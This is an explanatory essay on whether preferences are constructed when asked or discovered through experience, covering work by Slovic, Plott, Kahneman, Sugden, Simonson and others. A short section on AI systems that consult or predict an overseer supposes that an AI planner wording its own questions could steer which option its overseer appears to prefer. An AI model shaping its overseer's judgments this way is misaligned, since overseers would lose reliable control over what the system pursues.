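# Constructed versus discovered preferences: the case that values stabilize with experience

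## What constructed and discovered preferences are

A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations are salient then. A discovered preference exists before the question, and the person learns what it is through experience, feedback and reflection. Psychologists and economists have disagreed since the 1970s about which kind people usually express when they say what they want.

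The difference matters to anyone who relies on people's answers, which now includes AI systems. Suppose an AI system is planning road-safety spending and asks its overseer, the human whose judgment it seeks or predicts before acting, to choose between two programmes. About 600 people die on the country's roads each year. Programme X would cut that to 500 for $55 million a year, and Programme Y would cut it to 570 for $12 million. The overseer favours X. She may have favoured it before the system asked, or she may have formed the preference while answering.

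*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment that put this problem to people, without the AI system. Slovic ran it with Amos Tversky and a third colleague. When respondents simply chose between the programmes, 67% took X. Other groups saw the same table with one of its four numbers missing, and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Someone who writes $40 million as the cost of X would prefer Y when X costs $55 million. By this measure, only 4% of the answers favoured X. Both versions described the same programmes, with X saving 70 more lives than Y for an extra $43 million, or roughly $614,000 a life. Different people answered the two versions, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by chance differences between the groups.

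### Preference, consistency and anomaly

A preference is a comparison between alternatives. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that psychologists separate preference from desire, which has a single object. Economists usually infer preferences from what people choose ("revealed" preferences), while philosophers and some social scientists ask people directly ("stated" preferences).

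In standard theory, a consistent set of preferences is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z. Her preferences must also stay the same when the options are described differently or when the method of asking changes. Economists and psychologists call the requirement about the method of asking procedure invariance, and the road-safety answers violate it. An anomaly is a regular pattern of choice that standard preference theory rules out. Mistakes such as ticking the wrong box don't count as anomalies, because they should fall in all directions.

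### Preference reversal

In a preference reversal, one person chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, set out to produce the effect with pairs of bets such as this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
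| $ bet | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

The P bet offers a high probability of a modest win, and the $ bet a low probability of a large one. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket for each bet. They chose the P bet about half the time, but 127 of them reversed their preference every time they had done so, later asking more for the $ bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet but asking more for the P bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Students who reversed had rated their preference for the P bet as strongly as students who did not, so they were not indifferent when they chose.

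Those students were imagining the money. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets for cash on a roulette wheel, under a selling procedure that rewarded them for naming their true price. They made each choice and set each price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. Six still reversed their preferences on every pair where they could, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973), found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, 87% of the gamblers who chose the P bet asked a higher price for the $ bet.

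Carelessness could in principle explain some of this, so Lichtenstein and Slovic modeled it. Their model assumes that a student truly prefers the P bet with the same probability p in both tasks, but misreports at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The proportions of the four possible response patterns then determine the product p(1 − p). This product cannot exceed 0.25, but the value calculated from the data did in all three of their experiments. Because the excess was small, they also tested p = 0.5, where the product is exactly 0.25 and the two kinds of contradiction should be equally common whatever the error rates. In the first experiment, 42.5% of responses combined a choice of the P bet with a higher price for the $ bet, and 3.1% showed the opposite pattern.

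Their own explanation is that people evaluate the bets differently in the two tasks. Someone setting a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. Someone choosing has no such starting point and can compare the bets feature by feature. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The larger the $ bet's prize was relative to the P bet's, the more often people bid higher for the $ bet (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes was almost unrelated to which bet they chose (−0.03). Differences in the possible loss strongly affected choices (0.82) but had no such effect on bids.

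### The endowment effect

The other anomaly, which does not involve gambles, is the endowment effect, the tendency to keep a good, or to ask more for it, merely because one has received it. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give to get a good, and willingness to accept is the least she would take to part with it. Standard theory allows a small gap between them, because an owner is richer than a buyer by the value of the object, but for a cheap object the two should be nearly equal.

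Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave coffee mugs to a random half of their participants and opened a market. Since chance decided who got a mug, owners and non-owners should have liked mugs equally on average. Under the Coase theorem, if trading is easy, the mugs should end up with the half of the group who value them most, whoever held them at the start. About half of those people would have started without a mug, so about half the mugs should have changed hands. Fewer did in every market, and in one the median seller wanted $5.75 while the median buyer would pay $2.25.

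A general reluctance to trade cannot explain the shortfall, because the market reached the predicted volume when participants traded tokens whose cash value the experimenters had fixed. Trading fell short only with goods that people had to value for themselves. Kahneman and colleagues report that the effect persisted in markets with opportunities to learn, but later field experiments with experienced traders called that finding into question.

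### Why psychologists concluded that preferences are constructed

Slovic opens his article with a joke about three baseball umpires, which Tversky and Richard Thaler had used before him. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The joke illustrates three views of values. Values might exist like body temperature, which people report with some error. People might know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. Or people might construct their values when they answer questions about them. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third view.

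His argument rests on procedure invariance, the principle that choosing and pricing should reveal the same ordering, just as a pan balance and a sliding scale give the same ranking of two objects by weight. People's answers differ systematically between the two methods, so the method must affect the answer. A reversal could instead come from intransitive preferences, which run in a circle. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two explanations in 1990 by adding a sum of cash to the options. Suppose a woman chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but prices the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $6. If she then prefers $5 in cash to the $ bet, she has overpriced that bet, judged by her own choices. Only 10% of the reversals were intransitive. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, and overpricing of the $ bet alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the observed patterns.

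Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1992), in *Behavioral Decision Research*, reached the constructive view by studying the strategies people use to decide. They held that people adapt their strategy to the task. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, add that because people can process only a limited amount of information, they often have no well-defined preference and build one by whatever method suits the task. The road-safety problem fits this account. When people choose between options, they can go by the most important feature, the number of deaths, and can easily justify doing so. When they fill in a missing cost instead, they have to trade money against lives.

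Slovic limits his thesis to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and environmental policies. For these, he argues, people do not read their preferences off "some 'master list'".

The evidence also falls somewhat short of supporting the third umpire's position. If two equivalent questions get conflicting answers, at least one answer misreports any preference ordering that existed beforehand, but there may still have been one. The woman in the example may prefer the P bet and be bad at setting prices. Slovic himself cautions that saying people "overprice" a bet does not mean that their choices express the true preference.

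### The reply, in three claims

That gap leaves room for the opposing view, which the economist Charles Plott set out in 1996 as the discovered preference hypothesis. Its defenders can accept every result above and answer that the participants were new to the task. It combines three claims:

1. A preference exists before anyone asks about it.
2. Experience, with feedback and reflection, reveals it to the person who has it.
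3. Her choices then become consistent.

Consistency is the easiest of these to observe, because an experimenter can repeat a task and see whether the anomaly shrinks. Slovic cites two teams of economists who made preference reversals disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But a person might become consistent because inconsistency costs her money, without learning anything about what she likes. She might also form a taste during the trials that she did not have at the start. Evidence for the third claim, that choices become consistent, therefore does not settle whether the other two are true.

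In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student who played for real points has chosen the P bet over the $ bet all three times. But he has priced the P bet at 400 points each time and the $ bet at 500, 650 and finally 550. Lichtenstein walks him through a "money pump". He buys the $ bet from her for 550 points, swaps it for the P bet, which he prefers, and sells her the P bet for 401. He ends up with neither bet and 149 fewer points, and she can repeat the cycle for as long as he keeps to his answers. He follows the argument and concedes that something may have to change. But he says that cutting his price for the $ bet to 399 would be "just to make myself look rational", and that he would still be happier playing the P bet. Of the 11 students interviewed this way, nine eventually changed an answer and two refused.

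This student's answers are stable but inconsistent. Stability means giving the same answer to the same question on different occasions, while consistency concerns how answers to different questions fit together. Someone who chose the P bet and priced it higher today, then chose the $ bet and priced it higher next week, would be consistent each time but unstable over the week. Prior existence is a separate matter of where an answer came from. An official who always picks the programme that saves more lives may be consulting a settled view of what a life is worth or applying the same rule of thumb afresh each time, and an observer couldn't tell which from her choices.

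Researchers measure stability by test-retest agreement, which is how often a person gives the same answer to the same question on two occasions, or how close the two answers are. The student made the same choice and gave the same price for the P bet both times, but his two prices for the $ bet agreed less closely. High agreement is not evidence of consistency, because the measure only compares answers to the same question. A person whose answers agree poorly may still have an underlying preference and misreport it because she is tired or careless.

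### An AI system that predicts its overseer

Several cautious AI systems are designed to consult a human when unsure. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give a mathematical version. Their agent keeps a set of models of how the world might work, each with a probability. It takes the most probable models until they cover a fixed share of the total probability, say 95%, and picks the course of action with the highest worst-case expected reward among those models. It also has a mentor, who may be human, and keeps models of how the mentor acts. At each step, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the agent lets the mentor select the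 action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks the mentor falls towards zero. Their agent uses a model of the mentor only to decide whether to ask. A designer who wanted fewer interruptions could have the agent use a prediction of the mentor's answer instead of asking.

The mathematics does not require the mentor to have a settled preference. The mentor's policy may be random and may depend on everything that has happened so far. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, although one gives twice the reward of the other. An agent can learn to predict this mentor as well as anyone could by giving each action a probability of one half, and that prediction contains no preference between them. A similar difficulty arises with the official choosing between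 two road-safety programmes. A system that had learned from people's choices would predict X, and one that had learned from the costs they filled in would predict Y. Each could be accurate about its own kind of question. Treating either prediction as her judgment assumes that she has a fixed answer, one she would give again on another day, when asked in equivalent wording, and after relevant experience.

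Recent work on AI training questions that assumption. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on people's judgments of its outputs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that these judgments often express no genuine preference, and that a person's consistency can help to show when they do. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) stresses that collecting more answers does not help if the errors all lean the same way. Averaging removes random noise, but it would not narrow the gap between 67% and 4%. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that when people form preferences while dealing with an AI system, the system helps to produce the signals that its designers want it to satisfy. The road-safety planner would do this if it worded its own questions, since whether it asked its overseer to choose a programme or to fill in a missing cost could decide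 which programme the overseer appeared to want.

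## How people could learn what they want

Charles Plott set out the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He begins the chapter by noting that economists have studied individuals mainly to explain groups, such as markets and committees. They have seldom asked how people think, he writes, whereas psychologists began with thought itself. An economist who wants to explain groups can ignore someone's first answer to an unfamiliar question, provided that people's choices settle into an orderly pattern when they trade and vote regularly.

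### Plott's hypothesis

Plott claims that people's values stabilize with experience. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, quotes the core of his argument. Plott argues that biases can influence what a person does when she faces an unfamiliar task, but that with enough incentive and experience she arrives at "considered choices", which reflect stable underlying preferences. He calls this a "process of discovery" and leaves it to psychologists to explain departures from the predictions of rational choice models.

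Practice lets a person try more than one response, feedback shows her what each one led to, and incentives give her a reason to care. Most of the students who played Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets for cash still reversed their preferences, but a defender of the hypothesis can reply that three rounds of practice are too few.

Sugden recounts that the economists Vernon Smith, Glenn Harrison and Ken Binmore used essentially the same argument as Plott to defend expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, in which a person weights the value of each outcome by its probability. They added that the decisions of most interest to economists are ones in which people get the chance to notice and correct their mistakes. Even Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who set out a rival account of risky choice in their 1979 paper on prospect theory, wrote there that people normally correct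 such anomalies once they realise that their preferences are inconsistent, but that in many situations they never get the opportunity. Sugden notes that they offered no evidence for this.

### What would count against it

Ferreira and Gravel (2024), in *Revealing preference discovery*, put "sufficient" in quotation marks when they describe the practice that Smith, Plott and Binmore have in mind. The quotation marks are warranted because, unless someone says in advance how much practice is enough, any anomaly can count as a sign that people needed more. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001) had already raised this worry in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, observing that the discovered preference hypothesis appears to protect expected utility theory from contrary experimental evidence. They responded by working out which distortions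 an experimenter should expect if the hypothesis were true, and then looking for designs that control for them.

Ferreira and Gravel make the hypothesis testable by recording the order of a person's choices. In their models, a person behaves as if she discovers her definite preference between two options only once she has tried both. Suppose she picks tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday. If she had never drunk coffee before, the switch isn't evidence against discovery, because she may have been finding out what coffee is like. If she had already tried both drinks and still goes back and forth, her choices contradict the models. An economist who ignored the order would see the same inconsistency in both cases.

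This clarity depends on assuming that one trial is enough, which a defender of Plott could reject. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (2007), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden suggest a test that doesn't need this assumption. They reason that if experience works by removing errors, anomalies should become rarer as people gain experience, not just less one-sided. Suppose participants in a preference-reversal experiment began by overpricing the $ bet and later made as many mistakes in one direction as in the other. The systematic pattern would be gone, but they would be no closer to a consistent ordering.

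### Kahneman's objection

In a comment published alongside Plott's chapter, Kahneman objected, according to Sugden, that Plott kept assuming people were rational whatever they did. Plott used the rational model to explain rational behaviour, but when people behaved irrationally he treated their rationality as latent and added a special mechanism to explain the lapse. Kahneman called this use of two kinds of explanation "deeply problematic".

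He compared it with the study of vision. People judge distances well, but in fog they overestimate them. This error shows that they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge correctly in clear air. Accurate judgments therefore need explaining as much as errors do, and sometimes one mechanism explains both. A psychologist who followed Plott's strategy would treat the accurate judgments as self-explanatory and look for causes only of the errors.

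In Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation, people price a bet by starting from its prize. This habit leads them to overprice the $ bet, but it gives a sensible price for the P bet, because the $4 prize is within a few cents of what that bet is worth on average. An economist who saw only the price of the P bet might conclude that the student had a well-formed preference.

Kahneman came to defend a version of underlying preferences, and his objection does not show that they are absent. In 2015 Sugden sent him a draft of *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, written with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux. The paper criticises economists who picture a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell, attribute every mistake to the shell, and take the agent's rationality for granted. Sugden thought he was developing Kahneman's point against Plott, but Kahneman disagreed.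 He replied that people often feel that some of their choices express their "true self" better than others, for instance those they make when calm or after reflection.

Kahneman offered two informal observations. People who imagine losing a ticket often say they would not buy another, although they would still buy one after losing the same sum in cash. When he asked about the lost ticket first and the cash second, people often switched from not buying to buying. When he reversed the order, they stuck with buying. He inferred that they trusted their answer about cash more. His second observation was about a choice between public health programmes, where people's answers depend on whether they read about lives saved or lives lost. When shown that their answers conflicted, people were "dumbfounded" and could not say which one was really theirs.

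Kahneman's remarks are weak evidence because he gave no numbers, but they suggest a narrower hypothesis than Plott's. A person may have one answer she would endorse over her other answers on some questions, and no such answer on others, however long she reflects. Sugden replied that people have a latent preference on any question where they can reliably identify which answer is theirs. He and Kahneman ended up disagreeing largely about how often people can do this.

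### Learning the task and learning the taste

In 2005, the economists Braga and Starmer distinguished two kinds of learning from experience. Institutional learning is learning how the task works, such as the rules of an auction or what happens to a seller who asks too much. Value learning is finding out what one likes. In the mug markets of Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, a seller who repeatedly fails to find a buyer learns about the market, but she would learn more about what the mug is worth to her by using it at home.

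Loomes and colleagues draw a similar line between repeated markets and repeated consumption. In most laboratory markets, the only feedback people receive is the price and whether their own offer succeeded. The authors argue that such feedback could correct people only by punishing mistakes, and they work out which mistakes it punishes. Take an auction in which the highest bidder buys and pays the second-highest bid, and a woman to whom a mug is really worth $6:

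| Her bid | Market price | What happens | Reason to change her bid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $7 | She buys and loses $1 | Yes, downwards |
| $8 | $5 | She buys and gains $1 | No |
| $4 | $5 | She misses a mug priced below its value to her | Yes, upwards |
| $4 | $7 | She does not buy, and would not want to at that price | No |

Her bid is wrong by $2 in every row, but the error costs her something in only two. So most people's bids may still differ from their underlying values after many rounds. Loomes and colleagues conclude that market discipline should remove anomalies from the market price well before it removes them from everybody's bids, because the price depends on traders at the margin between buying and not buying.

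The woman in the top row will lower her bid only if she can tell that $7 was too much, which requires some idea of what the mug is worth to her. She learns the price from the auction, but if she has no clear idea of the mug's value, she may take the price as a hint about it, an effect called shaping. Bids that become more consistent over repeated auctions are therefore good evidence that people have learned how to bid, but much weaker evidence that they have learned what they like.

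### Learning by sampling

People would hardly need value learning if they could predict what they will enjoy. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) report that people seem to predict fairly well when an experience is familiar and immediate, but that much other research finds systematic errors. One of the three had assumed she would dislike celeriac, but liked it when she finally tried it.

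People can easily go on avoiding something they would like, because trying it usually means giving up something else. Delaney and colleagues build their account on that trade-off. A woman who eats one piece of fruit a day might know that an apple is worth 5 to her and believe that a pear is worth 4, when its true value to her is 6. If she goes by her best guess, she never buys a pear and never discovers her mistake. If she also believes that a plum is worth 6, when its true value is 4, she buys one, is disappointed, and returns to apples.

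At first she overestimated plums by 2 and underestimated pears by 2, so her average error was zero. She is now right about plums but still puts pears 2 too low, so her average error is −1. People correct guesses that are too high by acting on them, but guesses that are too low keep them from trying the option and finding the mistake. Learning therefore stops with a pessimistic bias. By then she seems to have a well-discovered preference, because she chooses apples every day and never contradicts herself, even though a pear would be worth 1 more to her each day.

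A woman who looked ahead might try a pear anyway. Suppose she thinks it equally likely to be worth 2 or 6, which averages to her guess of 4. She loses 1 on average by trying one, because she gives up an apple worth 5. But there is an even chance that she will gain 1 on every later day when she can buy pears. She comes out ahead, on average, if more than two such days remain. If the shop stocks pears only one day in four, she needs more than eight days left.

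Delaney and colleagues use this reasoning to predict that people will be less likely to try a good that is rare, that makes a poor first impression, or that they find beside attractive alternatives. They also predict that people with little time left or little to spend will try fewer goods, because they have less future consumption to improve.

#### The online experiment

To test these predictions, the three economists ran an online game in 2018, which 646 people in the United States completed. Participants played 10 or 20 rounds, with a budget of 3 or 6 units per round to spend on bread and whichever of ten imaginary fruits the software offered. Bread was always available and worth 65 points a unit. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, which differed between participants, and the software showed a starting guess that could be too high or too low. Once participants bought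 a unit of a fruit, they could see its true value for the rest of the game. They earned a dollar for every 1,000 points and made $4.80 on average from the game.

Most people tried most of the fruits and then stopped. Of those who played 20 rounds, 50.2% tried every fruit, compared with 15.9% of those who played 10. In the longer game, three-quarters bought nothing new in the last five rounds. By the end of that game, the software had offered the average participant 98.5% of the fruits, so lack of opportunity was not the main reason they stopped. The other predictions mostly held too. People were more likely to have tried a fruit if it appeared often or came with a high starting guess, and less likely if the other fruits were worth more. Once participants had made enough choices for a reversal to be possible, they also reversed their choices less as the game went on.

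The pessimistic bias appeared as well. The starting guesses were almost exactly right, with a mean error of −0.16 points that could easily have been chance. By round 20 the mean error was −2.04, even counting the fruits whose values people had already learned. For fruits they had still not tried, the guesses were too low by about 15 points, half the 30-point range of values.

The estimate of how many people were stuck depends on how much risk one expects them to take. Delaney and colleagues first counted as stuck anyone who had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had missed at least one that was better. In the 20-round game, this was 32.8% of participants. The figure fell to 12.4% when they counted only people who had also tried every fruit that a far-sighted player might find worth the risk. Participants lost few points overall. In the last round of the longer game, they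 earned 95.4% of the points they could have earned by choosing according to the true values.

Delaney and colleagues conclude that such losses could go on forever, but 20 rounds cannot establish that. People who know that a game is about to end have good reason to stop experimenting, so some of the levelling off may reflect the approach of the last round. Also, people with 10 rounds ahead of them tried more of the available goods in the first round than people with 20, although they had less to gain from doing so. This fits poorly with far-sighted sampling, and Delaney and colleagues have no explanation for it.

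The game is also limited as a test of Plott's hypothesis, because the experimenters created each participant's "tastes" and arranged for a single purchase to reveal them perfectly. The results show how people explore when there is something definite to discover, but they cannot show that people's own tastes exist in this form before anyone asks.

The experiment undermines the common inference that someone who gives the same answer year after year has discovered what she wants, because she may have stopped trying alternatives. Delaney and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for houses, jobs and partners, which people can rarely sample in small amounts, and worse still when a person cannot judge the result even afterwards, as with gifts to charity or the protection of an environment. Similarly, the official choosing between road-safety programmes never sees how many people would have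 died under the programme she rejected, so years in the job may teach her little about whether she chose what she would want.

### Learning from goods that come together

In the fruit game, each purchase revealed the value of one fruit exactly. Outside the laboratory, people usually meet several things at once and have to work out which of them they enjoyed. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, treat this as a problem in statistics. The enjoyment a person gets from an experience is

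u = α + x′β + ε

Here x lists how much of each good the experience contained, and β lists what a unit of each good is really worth to her. Multiplying each amount by its value and adding up the results gives x′β. The baseline α is a level of enjoyment that she already knows, and ε is a random disturbance, such as her mood that day, with mean zero and variance σ². She does not know β, so she estimates it by finding the values that best fit all her past experiences, as in an ordinary regression.

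The precision of her estimates depends on which goods she has had together. If X is a table with one row for each past experience, the variances of her estimates are the diagonal entries of σ²(X′X)⁻¹. When each entry of X records whether a good was present, the entries of X′X are the number of times she has had each good and each pair of goods together.

If a woman visits a café ten times and has coffee alone on five visits and cake alone on the other five, X′X has 5 in both diagonal places and 0 elsewhere. With σ² equal to 1, each estimate has a variance of 1/5, or 0.2. If she instead has coffee and cake together nine times and coffee alone once, she has coffee ten times, cake nine times and both nine times, so X′X has the rows (10, 9) and (9, 9). Its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1.11).

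| Variance of her estimate of | Five coffees alone, five cakes alone | Nine of both together, one coffee alone |
|---|---|---|
| the value of coffee | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| the value of cake | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| the value of the two together | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| the difference between them | 0.40 | 4.11 |

The figures in the right-hand column are easy to understand without matrices. A single noisy experience has a variance of 1. She has coffee and cake together on nine visits, so her estimate of their combined value has a variance of 1/9, or 0.11. She has coffee without cake only once, so her estimate for coffee has a variance of 1. She can value cake only by subtracting that estimate from the combined one, so its variance is 1 + 0.11, or 1.11.

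The bottom row matters most here because a preference is a comparison. Suppose coffee is really worth 1 more to her than cake. If the disturbances are normally distributed, as in the model, she will rank the two wrongly about 6% of the time after the separate visits and about 31% after the mostly joint ones. If she had always ordered both, she could never tell how much each was worth, because a total of 10 fits 5 and 5 as well as 9 and 1.

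An eleventh visit with both coffee and cake reduces the variance of the difference only from 4.11 to 4.10, while a cake by itself reduces it to 2.00. Della Lena and colleagues prove similar results more generally. A person learns most about her tastes overall from goods that come one at a time. She learns more slowly from bundles built around the goods that she already consumes most, and most often together, and faster from bundles that break up the usual combinations.

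This gives whoever arranges the experiences some power over what a person learns. Suppose our café customer values coffee and cake at 5 each, but they are really worth 6 and 4 to her. Together they bring her the 10 she expected, on average, so she has no reason to revise either estimate. If coffee were really worth 8, the pair would bring her 12, and she might credit some of the extra 2 to the cake, which she already overrates. The paper suggests that a firm could use bundling to keep customers mistaken, and gives Microsoft's supplying of Internet Explorer with Windows as an illustration. Its results are mathematical, however, and concern an ideal learner who uses her entire history. Real people do worse, because fallible memory and mistaken judgments of past experiences can lead them to choose badly, as Kahneman (1997) points out in *New challenges to the rationality assumption*.

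Della Lena and colleagues also conclude that unstable answers don't prove a person has nothing to discover, which helps Plott's side. A person whose experiences overlap heavily will give shifting and locally inconsistent valuations, much like those that Slovic attributes to construction, even though her underlying tastes never change and she learns as well as anyone could. But the same mathematics implies that experience, however long, reveals tastes only if it is varied and, as the fruit game showed, only if people keep sampling. Discovery then still depends on the assumption, common to both models, that β stays fixed while the person learns. Someone who comes to like coffee by drinking it has changed her taste, and no amount of data on her earlier cups would have revealed the preference she ends up with.

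## Why a stable answer may still have been constructed

A woman who has ordered coffee every morning for ten years may have learned early on that she prefers it to tea, or she may have picked it on the first day because it was at the top of the menu and stuck with it. Consumer choice researchers debated this ambiguity in the *Journal of Consumer Psychology* in 2008. Itamar Simonson, who had helped build the case for constructed preferences, had told his colleagues that they were overstating it.

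### Inherent preferences

Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow*, accepts that the wording of a question and the options on offer often affect what people choose. But he objects to the sweeping conclusion that preferences are "inherently constructive", a phrase Bettman and colleagues had used of consumer choice. He argues that some of the key demonstrations used unusual tasks. He thinks much of the rest shows only that people find absolute values and trade-offs hard to judge, and so rely on whatever comparison is available. On this view, the people who answered the road-safety question clearly preferred fewer deaths and lower costs, and had trouble only with deciding how many dollars a life is worth.

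This diagnosis considerably weakens the case for discovered preferences, because people who have no settled rate of exchange between money and lives have no settled preference between Programmes X and Y either. Simonson could reply that the rate exists and is merely hard to put into numbers, but the road-safety answers don't show that.

Simonson claims that people have inherent preferences, lasting dispositions to like or dislike things, which may show only once they experience the thing. In *Regarding inherent preferences*, his reply to his critics, he describes someone who has never tasted licorice or chili peppers. She has no stored attitude to licorice, conscious or otherwise, but he assumes that how much she will like these foods is already largely determined, although the context may mask it. He expects such dispositions to matter most when people taste or use a thing, because reference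 points are then less prominent than when they compare descriptions.

Bettman, Luce and Payne replied to Simonson in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They find the notion of an "inherent" preference unclear, and they argue that preferences can be both stable and constructed. They also note that construction can affect how much people enjoy something, as well as their predictions of whether they will. The effect on enjoyment challenges the strongest part of Simonson's case, because if a pillow's label changes how well someone sleeps on it, trying it for a night does not remove the influence of context.

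### A model with both parts

Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference*, side partly with Simonson but want a theory that includes both kinds of preference. One model they discuss, which Simonson had published with Amos Tversky in 1993, is

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S)

x is an option and S is the set of available options. v(x) is the value of x to the person regardless of what she compares it with, g(x, S) is the value the comparison adds or subtracts, and θ is the weight of the comparison. If θ is zero, her choices are consistent with standard theory.

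Suppose S also includes how the ministry asks the question, and v is 3 for Programme X and 4 for Programme Y. Seeing the two side by side draws the official's attention to the deaths and adds 2 to X, so she chooses X by 5 to 4. She will do so every year as long as the ministry presents the choice in that form. A second official, unaffected by context, has a v of 5 for X and 4 for Y, so she also chooses X every year. An observer can't tell the two officials apart from their choices, which give information only about V, not its parts. Kivetz and colleagues acknowledge that people may construct seemingly stable preferences afresh each time they meet the same context.

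Defenders of discovered preferences have a good argument that not every preference is constructed. In the asymmetric dominance effect, more people choose option A over option B when the experimenter adds a decoy that is worse than A in every respect but better than B in some. The decoy can sway only people who already want more of each good feature, so at least that preference must exist before the question. But they may not have decided beforehand how much of one feature they would give up for another.

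Kivetz and colleagues would say that the lasting part of a preference is more general than a liking for particular products. A consumer may have a disposition towards faster computing, they suggest, but work out only in the shop how many processor cores that requires. Similarly, a child who has never eaten chocolate can have a disposition towards sweet foods, and will show it by preferring chocolate to broccoli on first tasting them.

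### What would show either side to be wrong

Kivetz and colleagues admit that it is currently difficult to test whether an inherent or a constructed preference lay behind a particular choice. For example, Simonson immediately liked the pillow in his paper's title, although he had already been satisfied with how he slept. He may have had a dormant liking for such pillows, or something in the shop may have influenced him without his noticing. Kivetz and colleagues argue that a young theory deserves some leniency about testability. But Simonson adds in his rejoinder that inherent preferences can change while they are still dormant, which makes his claim even harder to refute. If someone predicts at twenty that she will like licorice, and she hates it when she first tastes it at thirty, her disposition may have changed in between.

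Simonson would be wrong, at least about a given product, if chance differences in how people first met it had a lasting effect on how much they enjoyed it. Matching answers to differently worded questions about important and unfamiliar options would count against the constructive view, since Slovic claimed that people construct their preferences for such options. Stable answers to one question would not count against it, because Bettman, Luce and Payne already allow for them. The combined model is the hardest to refute, since anyone can divide a choice, once it is made, into a lasting part and a contextual part. It can be tested only by estimating v in one context and using it to predict choices in another.

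A single experiment could test both views. It would give two randomly chosen groups different first choices, have everyone then try every option (people who never sample a good can't discover that they like it), and measure their preferences months later. The groups should end up with the same spread of tastes if people discover their preferences, whereas the early choices should still have an effect if people construct them. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* comes fairly close to this design. In two experiments, a decoy changed the weights that people learned to give to different features, and the effect persisted in a later choice task. Better memory for the favoured options was an unlikely explanation. One further task is a much shorter test than Simonson's "lasting" implies, but a preference that began with the experimenter's choice of decoy did persist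 after the decoy was gone.

### Preferences that people build and keep

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, suggested that both camps are right at different times, because people construct preferences when a kind of product is new to them and those preferences stabilize with experience. To observe this change, the researchers chose something about which nobody had preferences yet, an unpleasant noise resembling an emergency broadcast alert. Each sound had a loudness, a length in seconds and a number of points that counted towards the listener's pay.

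They divided 84 students into four groups for 20 practice trials:

| Group | What the students did |
|---|---|
| Information | Read descriptions of the sounds |
| Trial | Read the descriptions and heard the sounds |
| Easy choice | Chose between two sounds, one plainly better, and heard the one they chose |
| Hard choice | Chose between two sounds that involved a trade-off, and heard the one they chose |

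An easy choice might offer the same six seconds of noise for 0.15 points or for 0.13. A hard choice might offer that noise for 0.15 points or a louder noise of the same length for 0.40.

All the students then chose one sound from each of the 45 possible pairs of ten new sounds. They marked how sure they were of each choice and listened to the sound they had chosen. Finally, they divided 100 points among the ten sounds to show their relative preferences. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student gave fewer points to the sound she had chosen than to the one she had rejected.

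In the trial group, violations fell from 35% of the first nine choices to 21% of the last nine. They fell significantly in every group except the hard-choice one. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that preferences stabilize fastest when people face real trade-offs and make the effort these require. This would fit the results if the hard-choice students' preferences had mostly stabilized during practice. But the evidence for singling out effort is thin, because none of the planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference in total violations over the 45 choices.

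The results for the students' confidence were clearer. Those who had practised on easy choices were the most confident in their preferences, and significantly more confident than those who had practised on hard ones, though they were no more consistent. Hoeffler and Ariely suspect that these students mistook the ease of the task for knowledge of their own tastes. In the trial group, confidence started high and fell as the students ran into difficult trade-offs.

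Two further studies looked at the act of choosing. In the first, 182 students saw pairs of products such as microwaves and bicycles. Half chose between them and half only read about them. All then rated how important each feature was and marked a range of acceptable values around that rating. Those who had chosen gave narrower ranges, but the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.055). The students were also estimating what mattered to the average student, not to themselves.

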